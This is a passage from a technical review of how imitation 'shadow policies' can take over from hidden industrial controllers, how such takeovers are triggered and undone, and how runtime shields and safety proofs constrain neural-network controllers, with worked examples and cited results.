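The second remedy is to add random noise to the expert's commands during recording, as Marquez Julbe and colleagues did with their robot arm. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is enough even if the plant is unstable by itself, as long as the expert stabilises it. The noise doesn't have to move the plant in every direction, because it moves the plant in the directions the learner's errors would push it. On a simulated running robot, adding noise worked about as well as methods that query the expert repeatedly.

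Even a perfect imitation can meet unfamiliar states after a takeover. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, stress that outside disturbances and errors in the plant model also move a system away from its training data. The upper layer of their design is a policy trained to match both the expert's command and how that command changes with the state. In the one-variable example, matching the slopes would expose the mistake, because −0.7 and −0.15 differ by 0.55 however small x is. The lower layer is an adaptive controller that counteracts disturbances. The design would be hard to apply to an old controller with only an archive, because an ordinary log doesn't contain the slopes and the design assumes that engineers know part of the plant's dynamics.

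### A robot goalkeeper

In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, Fan and Obst (2026) measured how much an imitation improves when it learns from its own mistakes. In their simulation, a robot arm defends an air-hockey goal against a single shot and receives a new command 50 times a second. In some tests, the puck becomes invisible for up to half a second. The expert is a neural network with an internal memory, which the researchers trained by reinforcement learning and then froze. Smaller networks learned to imitate its commands without access to its internal state.

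An imitation trained only on the expert's runs saved 67.1 per cent of shots when the puck stayed visible. After one round of correction, an imitation of the same design saved 98.7 per cent. In the main study, the researchers first trained imitations on 20,000 runs under the expert. Imitations then controlled the arm for another 20,000 runs, while the expert supplied the command it would have given at each step. The researchers then trained new networks on both sets of runs.

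A separate test supports distribution shift as the explanation. The researchers measured how far each recent history of readings was from the nearest one in the training data. At the 95th percentile, this distance was 16.8 times as large for runs under an imitation as for runs under the expert. The jump in saves comes from one network design and one random seed, and the correction round also added training data, which may account for some of the gain. Even so, the result is strong evidence that an imitation can perform much worse when in control than its training suggests, and that the expert's corrections can close most of the gap.

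The researchers could get these corrections because they had access to the expert. While labelling the imitation's runs, the expert received the imitation's last command as an input and kept its own memory up to date. Engineers could sometimes collect similar corrections at a plant during a supervised trial. The shadow policy would run the plant for a short time while the hidden controller continued to receive the readings and engineers recorded its attempted commands. This would provide the corrections DAgger needs without hypothetical queries. The trial would work less well for a controller that assumes the plant has carried out its commands, because its memory would soon stop matching what happened.

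### A water tank that is easy to control

Barbeau and colleagues had no such corrections, and their proxy learned the pump rule only from the remote controller's messages. They tried training sets of 100 to 4,300 observations, taken five seconds apart. Accuracy was highest at 3,500 observations, or just under five hours of operation. They used seven passes through the data because twelve improved accuracy by only about 5 per cent and took 170 per cent longer.

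They then ran the trained proxy on live data in the simulator, and it kept the upper tank within the original controller's limits in a run of about 2,000 seconds. This shows that a policy learned purely by observation can run a plant, but this plant was easy to control. The proxy received three numbers and chose between "on" and "off", the behaviour it had to learn repeated in a regular cycle, and the plant tolerates small mistakes.

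Barbeau and colleagues say the proxy can run the plant for an arbitrarily long time after a disconnection. One short run is weak evidence for that, especially if the pump wears out or a pipe starts to leak. They contrast the proxy with an older method in which the controller sends a list of planned commands with each current one, and the plant uses the list if the connection fails. The list contains the controller's real decisions, so there is no imitation error. However, the list eventually runs out, and the method requires the controller's cooperation.

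### Drones under attack

Dash and colleagues tested takeovers under harder conditions, in which an attacker falsifies a drone's or rover's sensor readings. In their system, PID-Piper, a learned model then takes over from the vehicle's main controller. The model predicts the controller's output from the vehicle's current and target states. It has two stacked layers of LSTM, a type of recurrent network, followed by a sigmoid layer and two fully connected layers. They recorded 30 missions for each vehicle and used 24 for training and 6 for testing.

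To make the model respond less to false readings, the researchers cut its inputs from 44 to 24. They removed GPS values, raw motion-sensor readings, velocities and accelerations, which are so closely related that an error in one quickly affects the others. In a flight with false GPS readings, they compared the roll angles from the controller and both versions of the model with those the controller had chosen on the same route without an attack. The controller's angles differed by 8.09 degrees on average, those from the model with all 44 inputs by 5.85 degrees, and those from the model with 24 inputs by 0.86 degrees.

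Without an attack, the model's average error on three real vehicles was between 0.88 and 1.11 degrees. In winds of 15 to 35 kilometres an hour, it was between 0.96 and 1.38 degrees.

The model took over in 3 of 30 simulated missions in which there was no attack. All three missions still succeeded, and the paper reports a false-positive rate of zero because it counts a needless takeover as a false positive only if the mission then fails. The usual definition counts every needless takeover, which gives a rate of 10 per cent. Three successes are also weak evidence that needless takeovers are harmless, since they are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent in such missions.

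The researchers then attacked the vehicle in 30 simulated missions. Without a recovery method, it crashed every time. With PID-Piper, it never crashed and completed 25 missions, meaning it finished within 10 metres of its destination. In the other five, it missed by 14.5 metres on average. The researchers think these failures happened because the attack pushed the vehicle far off course near the end, leaving the model too little time to correct the error. An earlier method that replaces suspicious sensor readings with predicted ones completed only 4 of the 30 missions, though the researchers had to write their own version because its code was not public.

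On the real vehicles, PID-Piper succeeded in about 87 per cent of attacked missions. The researchers produced the attacks by changing the software rather than by physically interfering with the sensors. They excluded drastic, persistent attacks and attacks on every sensor at once. The results therefore support short takeovers while some readings are still reliable, but provide little evidence about flying a whole mission on the model.

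### When to switch

A lost connection is the clearest reason for a takeover, because the controller's commands have stopped arriving and the shadow policy has none to override. Tampering with messages can be almost as clear a reason. Barbeau and colleagues assume that a digital signature reveals any altered message, so their plant can disconnect without checking whether a command looks wrong.

A large residual is much weaker grounds for a takeover, because it doesn't show which of the two policies is wrong. If the level sensor fails and reads zero, as in the earlier example, the controller is right to keep the pump off, and an automatic takeover would overfill the tank.

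Let q be the chance that the controller is at fault when an alarm sounds, L the loss that a takeover would then prevent, and N the loss that a needless takeover would cause. Switching is worthwhile on average if

qL > (1 − q)N

If only one alarm in 1,600 is due to a real fault, as estimated earlier from the HAI data, L must be about 1,600 times N. That ratio might hold between an explosion and a brief loss of production, but probably not for most faults in a water plant.

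How to switch also depends on the time available. A large tank may take hours to empty, so an operator can investigate before deciding, but a drone can crash within seconds, so its switch has to be automatic. A cumulative-sum test like the one in PID-Piper is a reasonable trigger. Any delay makes the shadow policy's task harder. If the controller fails in the plant x′ = 1.2x + u and sends only zeros, a five-step delay multiplies the deviation by 2.5, and a 37-step delay multiplies it by about 850. The shadow policy would then take over in a state far outside its training data.

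### Starting from the right internal state

A shadow policy with memory must also start with the right internal state. The earlier PI controller, with K_p = 2 and K_i = 0.1, sends a command of 12 when its error is 1 and its past errors sum to 100. A shadow policy with the same gains but a sum of zero would start with a command of 2, and the sudden drop could disturb the plant as much as the original fault did.

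For this controller, the engineer can work out the sum from the last reliable command:

sum = (command − K_p × error) / K_i = (12 − 2) / 0.1 = 100

If somebody has tampered with the controller, its recent commands may be wrong. It is safer to keep a short history of its commands and use one from before the residuals began to rise.

A recurrent network's internal state has no such formula, so the network should run on live readings all the time instead of starting at the takeover. Fan and Obst erased the expert's memory at the moment the puck disappeared. When the puck stayed hidden for 400 milliseconds, the expert's save rate fell from 96.0 to 50.2 per cent. Erasing a shadow policy's memory at the takeover could do similar damage.

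A network that runs continuously takes any false readings into its memory until the alarm sounds. To allow for this, the software could save the network's internal state at regular intervals. At the takeover, it could restore a state from before the false readings began and rerun the later readings, leaving out those from any sensor now considered unreliable.

Engineers may also want to blend the old and new commands over several steps to avoid a jump, which makes sense for planned maintenance. If the controller is under attack, blending keeps part of the bad command in use for longer, so a limit on how fast the actuator can move is probably better.

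### Handing control back

PID-Piper returns control to the main controller when the gap between the model's commands and the controller's falls almost to zero. This suits attacks on sensors, because the controller is still sound and its commands become normal again once the readings do. The published pseudocode mistakenly clears the takeover flag at the start of every step, so a literal implementation would return control after a single step.

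Agreement with the shadow policy is a poor test for returning control if somebody has changed the controller. Suppose an intruder has lowered the pump's starting threshold from 30 to 20 per cent. The altered controller still agrees with the shadow policy through most of the cycle. If agreement were the only test, it would regain control of the pump as soon as the tank began to refill, then lose it again when the level next fell below 30 per cent. After suspected tampering, a person should check or reinstall the program before the controller returns.

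After a lost connection, the controller is probably sound but may have an outdated memory. For example, if a PI controller with a K_i of 0.1 receives an error of 1 for 600 steps while its commands have no effect, its command grows by 60. Returning control to it then could drive a valve fully open. Engineers can reset the controller if it allows that. Otherwise, they can let the shadow policy hold the plant near its target and wait until the controller's command settles close to the shadow policy's.

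The rule for returning control should be stricter than the rule for taking it, or small fluctuations will make control switch back and forth. The pump controller avoids the same problem by using separate thresholds for starting and stopping. Before returning control, engineers could require the shadow policy and the controller to agree for a minimum time that includes at least one pump start and one stop, because a changed threshold would show then.

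If the controller isn't ready to return and the readings are drifting away from those in the shadow policy's training log, keeping the shadow policy in charge becomes riskier with every step. Takeovers need a time limit, after which the plant shuts down or switches to a simple fallback controller that engineers have proved safe.

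## Safety proofs and shields built from an imitation

Engineers can prove very little about a controller whose code they can't read. A shadow policy is easier to analyse, especially if it is a small tree or a linear formula, so engineers may hope to prove it safe and apply the result to the controller. They may also build the shadow policy into a *shield*, a runtime component that replaces any proposed command it can't verify as safe.

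Before deployment, engineers can verify an imitation instead of the hidden controller. They can also use it as the fallback that supplies a shield's replacement commands, or to forecast the hidden controller's next several commands. The imitation must match the controller closely for verification and forecasting, but as a fallback it only needs to be safe.

### Transferring a proof to the original

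Proving that the shadow policy is safe does not by itself prove that the controller is safe, even if the two match. The match has usually been checked only in the situations in a log, while a safety proof has to cover every state the plant could reach.

Take the plant x′ = 1.2x + u again, and suppose it is unsafe when x goes beyond 1 in either direction. The shadow policy u = −0.7x gives x′ = 0.5x, so a plant that starts within the limits stays within them. Suppose the hidden controller also sends −0.7x for small deviations, but sends zero when x is beyond 0.5 in either direction, because its programmer assumed that such readings meant a broken sensor. If the log contains only small deviations, the shadow policy matches it perfectly. But if a disturbance pushes x to 0.6, the controller stops correcting it, and three steps later x is 1.04. The plant is now unsafe even though the proof is correct,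 because the proof applies only to the shadow policy.

The missing premise is a bound on the difference between the two commands in every reachable state. Call the difference w. Under the hidden controller, the plant then follows

x′ = 0.5x + w

If w always stays between −0.3 and 0.3, a state within 0.6 of zero stays there, because 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.6. More generally, if the imitation multiplies deviations by a factor a between 0 and 1 at each step, and the commands never differ by more than η, a state within η/(1 − a) of zero stays there. With η still 0.3 but an imitation that gives x′ = 0.9x, the guaranteed range grows from 0.6 to 3, which is too wide to prove safety if the limit is 1.

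The bound must hold over the whole range the argument relies on. If engineers know it only for states within 0.5 of zero, the argument fails, because the plant can go from 0.5 to 0.55, where the difference might be anything.

An average error of 0.3 does not prove safety, because the errors can fall on successive steps and build up. Suppose the commands differ by 1 on three successive steps and agree exactly on the next seven. The average difference is 0.3, but a plant that starts at zero goes to 1, 1.5 and then 1.75. A statistical bound on whole runs would be more useful, but it would hold only for most runs and only under the tested conditions.

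#### Computing the bound

When engineers have a network's weights, software can often calculate the bound. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) divides the possible states into regions and uses verification tools to find which commands the network could send in each. It then assumes that the network may send any of those commands from any point in the region. If the plant can't reach an unsafe state under that assumption, the real system is safe.

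Other methods use a simpler copy of the network. *ReachNN* (2019) approximates the network with a polynomial, bounds the approximation error, and includes that error when it calculates which states the plant can reach. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems Using Guaranteed Neural Network Model Reduction* (2023) uses a smaller network instead. It calculates the largest difference between the two networks, verifies the small one, and uses the difference to draw conclusions about the large one. In both cases, the researchers can examine the original network as closely as they need to.

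*Cocktail* (2021) combines several existing controllers into one new network and trains it to respond gradually to changes in its input, which makes it easier to verify. Because the new network is the one that will run, engineers don't need to transfer a safety proof to the original controllers or know how far the network differs from them.

Engineers can't compute such a bound for a hidden controller, but they can assume a range of behaviour and verify the plant for all of it. In the two-tank water plant, they might assume that the controller always starts the pump at a level between 28 and 32 per cent, then prove that the tank never runs dry for any threshold in that range. This is a safer use of the log than assuming a threshold of exactly 30 per cent. But if the controller has an unrecorded mode that keeps the pump off at 28 per cent, the assumption is false and the proof doesn't apply.

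### Verifying the first few steps

A proof that covers only a short period of operation needs a weaker assumption. *Non-divergent Imitation for Verification of Complex Learned Controllers*, by Abdelzad, Lee and colleagues, points out that earlier papers, including the one on VIPER, verified decision trees copied from neural networks without checking whether the results applied to the networks. Their own method is for *bounded model checking*, which examines every possible run up to a fixed number of steps. In VIPER's test on balancing a pole on a cart, the limit was only 10 steps.

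They measure an imitation by its *non-divergent path length*, the number of steps in a run before it first chooses a different command from the original. Suppose one tree makes a single mistake at step 5 of a 100-step run and another makes one at step 95. Both agree with the original at 99 per cent of steps, but their path lengths are 4 and 94. After the first disagreement, the plant may follow a different course, so later agreement doesn't help transfer the proof.

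The average path length, like the chance of any disagreement in a run, is the same whichever policy is in charge, so engineers can measure it from recordings of the original. If the tree is safe in every possible run of 10 steps and agrees with the controller for the first 10 steps of a particular run, then the controller was safe for those steps too. The chance that the controller does something unsafe in its first 10 steps is therefore at most the chance that the two disagree by then. This assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones and that the plant model in the proof is correct.

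For this argument, engineers need to know the share of runs that diverge before step 10, not just the average path length. An average of 50 could mean that half the runs diverge immediately and half agree for 100 steps.

#### Training for a late first mistake

To lengthen the path, Abdelzad and colleagues train mainly on the part of each run before the first disagreement. In each round, they:

1. Start 25 new runs under the original controller.
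2. Extend every run collected so far until the latest tree disagrees with the controller or the run ends.
3. Train a new tree on the steps up to and including the disagreement.

After 40 rounds, they keep the tree with the longest average path. They tested the method on neural networks that balance a pole on a cart, drive a car out of a valley and play Pong. In all three tasks, its trees had longer average paths than those from ordinary cloning with the same number of training examples. In a separate comparison on the pole task, Abdelzad and colleagues found that DAgger and VIPER had much higher error rates than cloning, and that these rates peaked in the first 20 steps. This may be because both methods use part of a small tree's capacity on states that only the learner reaches.

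Missing inputs also affected the results in Pong. The trees received seven whole numbers instead of the game's images, so situations that required different actions sometimes produced the same input. As cloning received more full-length games, its average path fell almost to zero, while the new method kept improving over the 40 rounds.

Unlike DAgger, this method never gives the learner control, so it could work from recordings of a hidden controller, at least for a batch process with clear starting points. A continuously running plant has no natural first step, so engineers would have to check runs that begin at many points in the log.

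### A program that guards a neural network

A shield enforces safety while the controller runs by intercepting each proposed command before it reaches the plant, so it doesn't need a proof about the controller. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes shields, which reject or replace unsafe commands, from safety filters, which change a command as little as possible. The survey also notes that runtime protection needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, so a monitor that only raises alarms isn't enough.

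In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) built a simple program to imitate a neural network, proved the program safe, and used it as a shield that overrides the network when necessary. They note that the proof doesn't automatically extend to the network.

#### Finding and proving the program

Engineers first choose a form for the program. For a pendulum that must stay upright, it is a weighted sum of the angle η and the angular velocity ω. The search starts with both weights at zero and changes them at random in small steps. It runs each version in simulation and favours versions whose commands stay close to the network's, with a large penalty for entering an unsafe state. One search produced

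u = −12.05η − 5.87ω

The next step is to find an *invariant*, a set of safe states that the plant can't leave while the program is in charge. Zhu and colleagues look for a polynomial E that satisfies three conditions:

- E(s) > 0 in every unsafe state
- E(s) ≤ 0 in every starting state
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the plant from s to s′

E starts at or below zero and never rises, so the plant never reaches a state where E is positive. In the one-variable plant, E = x² − 1 works for the program u = −0.7x because E is positive exactly when x is outside the limits of ±1, and each step reduces x² to a quarter of its previous value.

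If a single program can't be proved safe from every starting state, the method tries a smaller region around one of those states. It then finds another program for a starting state the first proof didn't cover, and continues until the proofs cover every starting state. A simulated oscillator with two variables, x and y, needed two programs, u = 0.39x − 1.41y and u = 0.88x − 2.34y. The combined program checks which invariant contains the current state and uses the matching formula.

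#### Overriding a command

At runtime, the shield receives the network's command and uses a model of the plant to predict the next state. If that state is inside the invariant, the shield passes the command on. Otherwise, it sends the program's command.

Suppose x is 0.9 in the one-variable plant and the network proposes u = 0. The predicted next state is 1.08, so the shield sends −0.63 instead and x falls to 0.45. If x is 0.5 and the network proposes u = 0.3, the predicted next state is 0.9. The shield allows 0.3, although the program would have sent −0.35, because the program could still keep the plant safe starting from 0.9.

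The safety guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how well the program imitates the network. A close imitation only makes it likely that the shield will rarely need to intervene. But imitation did help the researchers find a suitable program. For a pendulum with a tight limit on the control force, they failed to train a safe linear program directly, but quickly found one using the network as a guide.

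#### Results

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 simulated systems, each in 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. In seven of them, the network never entered an unsafe state and the shield never intervened. In the other eight, the network failed in some runs without a shield, and the shields prevented every failure. The table gives the results for five of these.

| System | Unsafe runs without shield | Interventions | Extra running time | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
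|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Pole on a cart | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

The last two columns show that the network was worth keeping because the program, though safe by itself, takes longer to bring the system to a steady state. Across all 15 systems, the shield added between 2 and 21 per cent to the running time, although the paper's introduction puts the overhead at less than a few per cent.

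The intervention counts should be treated with some caution. In a second experiment on the pendulum, with an invariant of the same complexity, the count was 40,542 instead of 65, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. That experiment does show a trade-off. A more complex polynomial reduced the interventions to 30,787 because it allowed the network more freedom, but for a self-driving car, a similar change raised the extra running time from 7 to 27 per cent.

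All the tests were in simulation, where the shield's equations describe the plant far better than they would in practice. The results are therefore strong evidence that the method works when the plant model is right, but weak evidence about what happens when the model is wrong.

### Comparing commands instead of states

A later system called Aegis uses a much simpler test. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, compare the network's command c with the command K from a linear fallback. If the two differ by more than a threshold λ, the shield sends K. For a quadcopter, the whole shield is

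K = −0.48η − 1.29ω; send K if |c − K| > 0.59, otherwise send c

The difference between c and K is the residual of a monitor that uses the fallback as its shadow policy. The shield intervenes when that monitor would raise an alarm. It also enforces the premise missing from the earlier argument, because the plant never receives a command more than λ from the fallback's. In the one-variable plant, a fallback of −0.7x and a threshold of 0.3 guarantee that once x is within 0.6 of zero, it stays within that range whatever the hidden controller does.

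Shi and colleagues verify the linear fallback but don't give a proof of this kind for their thresholds. They choose λ by repeated simulation, looking for a value that avoids unsafe states with as few needless interventions as possible. The evidence that the combined system is safe therefore comes from tests.

They also train the fallback without imitating the network, because the network may be unsafe and imitating it could teach the fallback unsafe behaviour. They start with a standard formula for controlling a linear plant, find starting states from which it would be unsafe, and adjust its weights to earn more reward from those states. The same objection applies to using a faithful shadow policy as a fallback, since it will copy the hidden controller's dangerous behaviour.

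Shi and colleagues compared Aegis with Zhu and colleagues' method on eight simulated systems. Without a shield, an average of 79 runs in 1,000 were unsafe. Both kinds of shield reduced this to zero.

| Average over eight systems | Zhu and colleagues' method | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions in 1,000 runs | 473 | 313 |
| Extra running time | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
| Extra memory | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |
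| Time to build the shield | 337 s | 112 s |

The choice of threshold mattered a great deal. With random thresholds, 117 runs in 1,000 were unsafe, more than with no shield at all. This can happen because each intervention sends the plant along a new path, where the network may make mistakes it would otherwise have avoided. Even a shield with a verified fallback can make a system more dangerous if its switching rule is wrong.

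Once a shield is running, it needs only the controller's inputs and outputs, which is why Shi and colleagues argue that shields suit proprietary controllers. However, tuning λ requires many simulated runs with the controller in charge, and engineers can't do those runs with an old controller in live service. They could use a shadow policy instead, but a threshold tuned to the shadow policy might be wrong for the controller. A threshold based on a calculation like the one for the one-variable plant avoids this problem.

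### What imitation cannot supply

#### A safety specification

A log of commands doesn't record which states are dangerous. A shadow policy can learn that the pump starts at 30 per cent, but not whether 25 per cent would be an inconvenience or a disaster. Engineers have to get the safety limits from people who know the plant.

Suppose those people say the upper tank must stay between 10 and 95 per cent full. With the pump off, the tank loses at most 1 per cent of its capacity each minute, and the shield checks it once a minute. The shield can override an "off" command whenever the level is below 11 per cent, provided the pump can refill the tank faster than it drains. A similar rule handles the upper limit. This shield doesn't use an imitation of the controller, and the original controller would never trigger it in normal operation.

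Some requirements, such as a minimum wait before the pump restarts, need memory. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a list of the commands allowed for each combination of observed state and memory state.

#### A plant model with bounded error

The shield also needs a bound on its prediction error. Suppose the next state of the one-variable plant can differ from the prediction by up to 0.1. The shield should allow a command only if the predicted state is within 0.9 of zero, so that the real state stays within 1. If the error could be as large as 0.6, even the fallback could take the plant outside that limit, from 1 to 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1.

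*BALLAST* uses such a margin in its shield for industrial networks. The shield widens its digital twin's forecast and rejects an action if any part of the widened forecast is unsafe. It also checks the twin by testing whether the flows of water balance. If they don't, even though the twin agrees with the sensors, somebody may have corrupted both.

Engineers can learn the plant model from data, but a proof then needs a bound on the learning error. In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) use a model that gives such a bound with a stated probability, assuming that the plant responds smoothly and that random disturbances have a known maximum size. They divide the possible states into small cells and calculate the range of probabilities of moving from one cell to another. They then remove every action that could lead to an unsafe state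 with a probability of 5 per cent or more.

One test used a realistic simulator of Earth-observing satellites, which fail if they run short of power or their reaction wheels spin too fast. The researchers collected 125,000 data points for each mode of operation and divided the states into 51,450 cells, which took 17 hours of computing. They then simulated 1,000 satellites that chose actions at random for up to ten orbits. All of the satellites failed without the shield, and none failed with it.

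The proof was much weaker than this result. It covered only the next two steps, or two minutes, and guaranteed safety for 59.6 per cent of the cells. For another 20.4 per cent, the method couldn't verify any action. When Reed and Lahijanian required safety at all times, it couldn't guarantee any action in any cell. They suspect that their six variables left out important information, such as which way each wheel was spinning.

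A hidden controller's log may be poor data for learning this kind of model, because a shield has to predict the effects of commands the controller would not normally send. Engineers may need equations based on the plant's physics, or careful experiments during a shutdown.

### When the plant changes

A shield that tests each command against a plant model remains valid if somebody changes the controller, because its proof doesn't depend on where the commands come from. The shield can become invalid if the plant wears out.

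Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, tested this with a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal among ten round obstacles. Their shield keeps the distance to each obstacle greater than the braking distance,

m v² / (2F)

where m is the vehicle's mass, v is its speed towards the obstacle and F is its maximum braking force. With a mass of 1, a speed of 2 and a force of 2, the braking distance is 1. If worn brakes reduce the force to 0.5, it becomes 4, but an outdated shield still allows the vehicle to come within a distance of 1 at that speed.

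The researchers changed the mass, braking force and acceleration force one at a time, and tested five trained controllers for 100 runs each at every setting. With the outdated shield, collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. Updating the values in the shield eliminated collisions at every setting. With weak brakes, the updated shield also intervened more often, as it should when stopping takes longer.

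The update took the correct values directly from the simulator. In a real vehicle, someone would have to measure the worn brakes or estimate their braking force from recent stops. The experiment shows that a correct update restores safety, but it doesn't show that engineers will notice in time that an update is needed.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) proves safety for any values of the uncertain quantities within stated bounds. The shield starts with cautious bounds and tightens them as it collects observations. In the vehicle example, the bounds might allow for very weak brakes until several stops showed that the brakes were stronger. If the brakes then wore out, the tightened bounds would be wrong unless the model also allowed for wear.

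The safety requirement can change as well. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) describes a shield prepared in advance for a family of possible requirements, so that a robot can adjust it quickly when it discovers a new obstacle. According to the paper, recomputing the whole shield could cause a fatal delay. Zhu and colleagues needed between four and ten minutes to build a new shield after a change to the plant. That was much faster than training their networks, which took 25 minutes or more, but far too slow for a vehicle already approaching an obstacle.

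*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that can adapt to a failed actuator and steer a robot towards goals it must eventually reach. An adjustable setting determines how strongly it steers. The shield changes the probabilities that a policy gives to its possible actions. Engineers with an old industrial controller would have to take these probabilities from a shadow policy or use a simpler shield.

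### The cost of needless interventions

An intervention is needless if the plant would have stayed safe without it. Some needless interventions are unavoidable, because a shield blocks any command it can't show to be safe, including many that are safe.

In the filtered oscillator, Zhu and colleagues found that 74 per cent of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision. The rest, about 24,000 in 1,000 runs, were unnecessary. They attribute these to the large penalty for unsafe states during the search, which favoured a cautious program over one that closely matched the network. In the eight-car platoon, by contrast, every intervention occurred in an unsafe situation. There were many because the network often repeated its mistake at the next step and needed several corrections before it could continue safely.

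Even necessary interventions can reduce performance. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the networks took an average of 13.3 steps to reach a steady state without a shield, 23.6 with one, and 25.1 with the fallback alone. This slowdown is surprisingly large for a shield that intervened less than once per run on average.

The harm from a needless intervention depends on the replacement command. When BALLAST rejects an action, it keeps the network's current configuration for one more interval, so the only loss is a chance to change the configuration. But overriding a valve command can disturb the plant. It can also make a PI controller's error sum keep growing, which moves the controller's commands further from what the shield allows at every step.

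A faithful imitation can reduce these drawbacks if engineers can also prove it safe. Its commands will be close to the hidden controller's normal commands, so switching between the two should cause a smaller jump. If engineers have to choose, a fallback with a wider proven safety region is usually better than a more faithful one, because the fallback acts only when the hidden controller's command has failed the test.

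### Forecasting several commands ahead

A shield that looks one step ahead already has the hidden controller's proposed command, so it doesn't need to predict it. To warn an operator earlier, a monitor must estimate what the controller will do next. It can do this by alternating between the shadow policy, which predicts the command for a given state, and the plant model, which predicts the state that results from that command.

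A forecast that assumes the current command will stay the same can be badly wrong. Suppose x is 1 in the one-variable plant, and the controller sends −0.7. If it kept sending −0.7, x would go to 0.5, −0.1, −0.82 and then −1.68, well past the limit. The real controller reduces its command as x falls, so x goes to 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.06. A monitor that used a shadow policy would avoid this false warning.

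There is little direct evidence on forecasting a hidden controller in this way. For discrete commands, the best existing measure is probably the non-divergent path length, which counts how many predicted commands in a row are correct. If a shadow policy is right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all of its next ten predictions right about 90 per cent of the time. Errors in the plant model lower this figure further, since a wrong predicted state can lead to a wrong predicted command.

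These forecasts are better suited to adding warnings than to cancelling interventions. Suppose a command would take the plant outside the invariant, but the shadow policy predicts that the controller will correct this two steps later. Letting the command through would avoid a needless intervention if the forecast were right, but if it were wrong, the fallback might no longer be able to recover the plant.

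A shield can check further ahead without predicting the hidden controller. *Towards Safe World Models* describes a method by Li and Bastani that checks whether the fallback could still bring the plant to safety after the proposed command. Engineers can easily calculate the fallback's future commands because they have its program. They don't have the hidden controller's program, so they could only forecast its commands, without the same guarantee.
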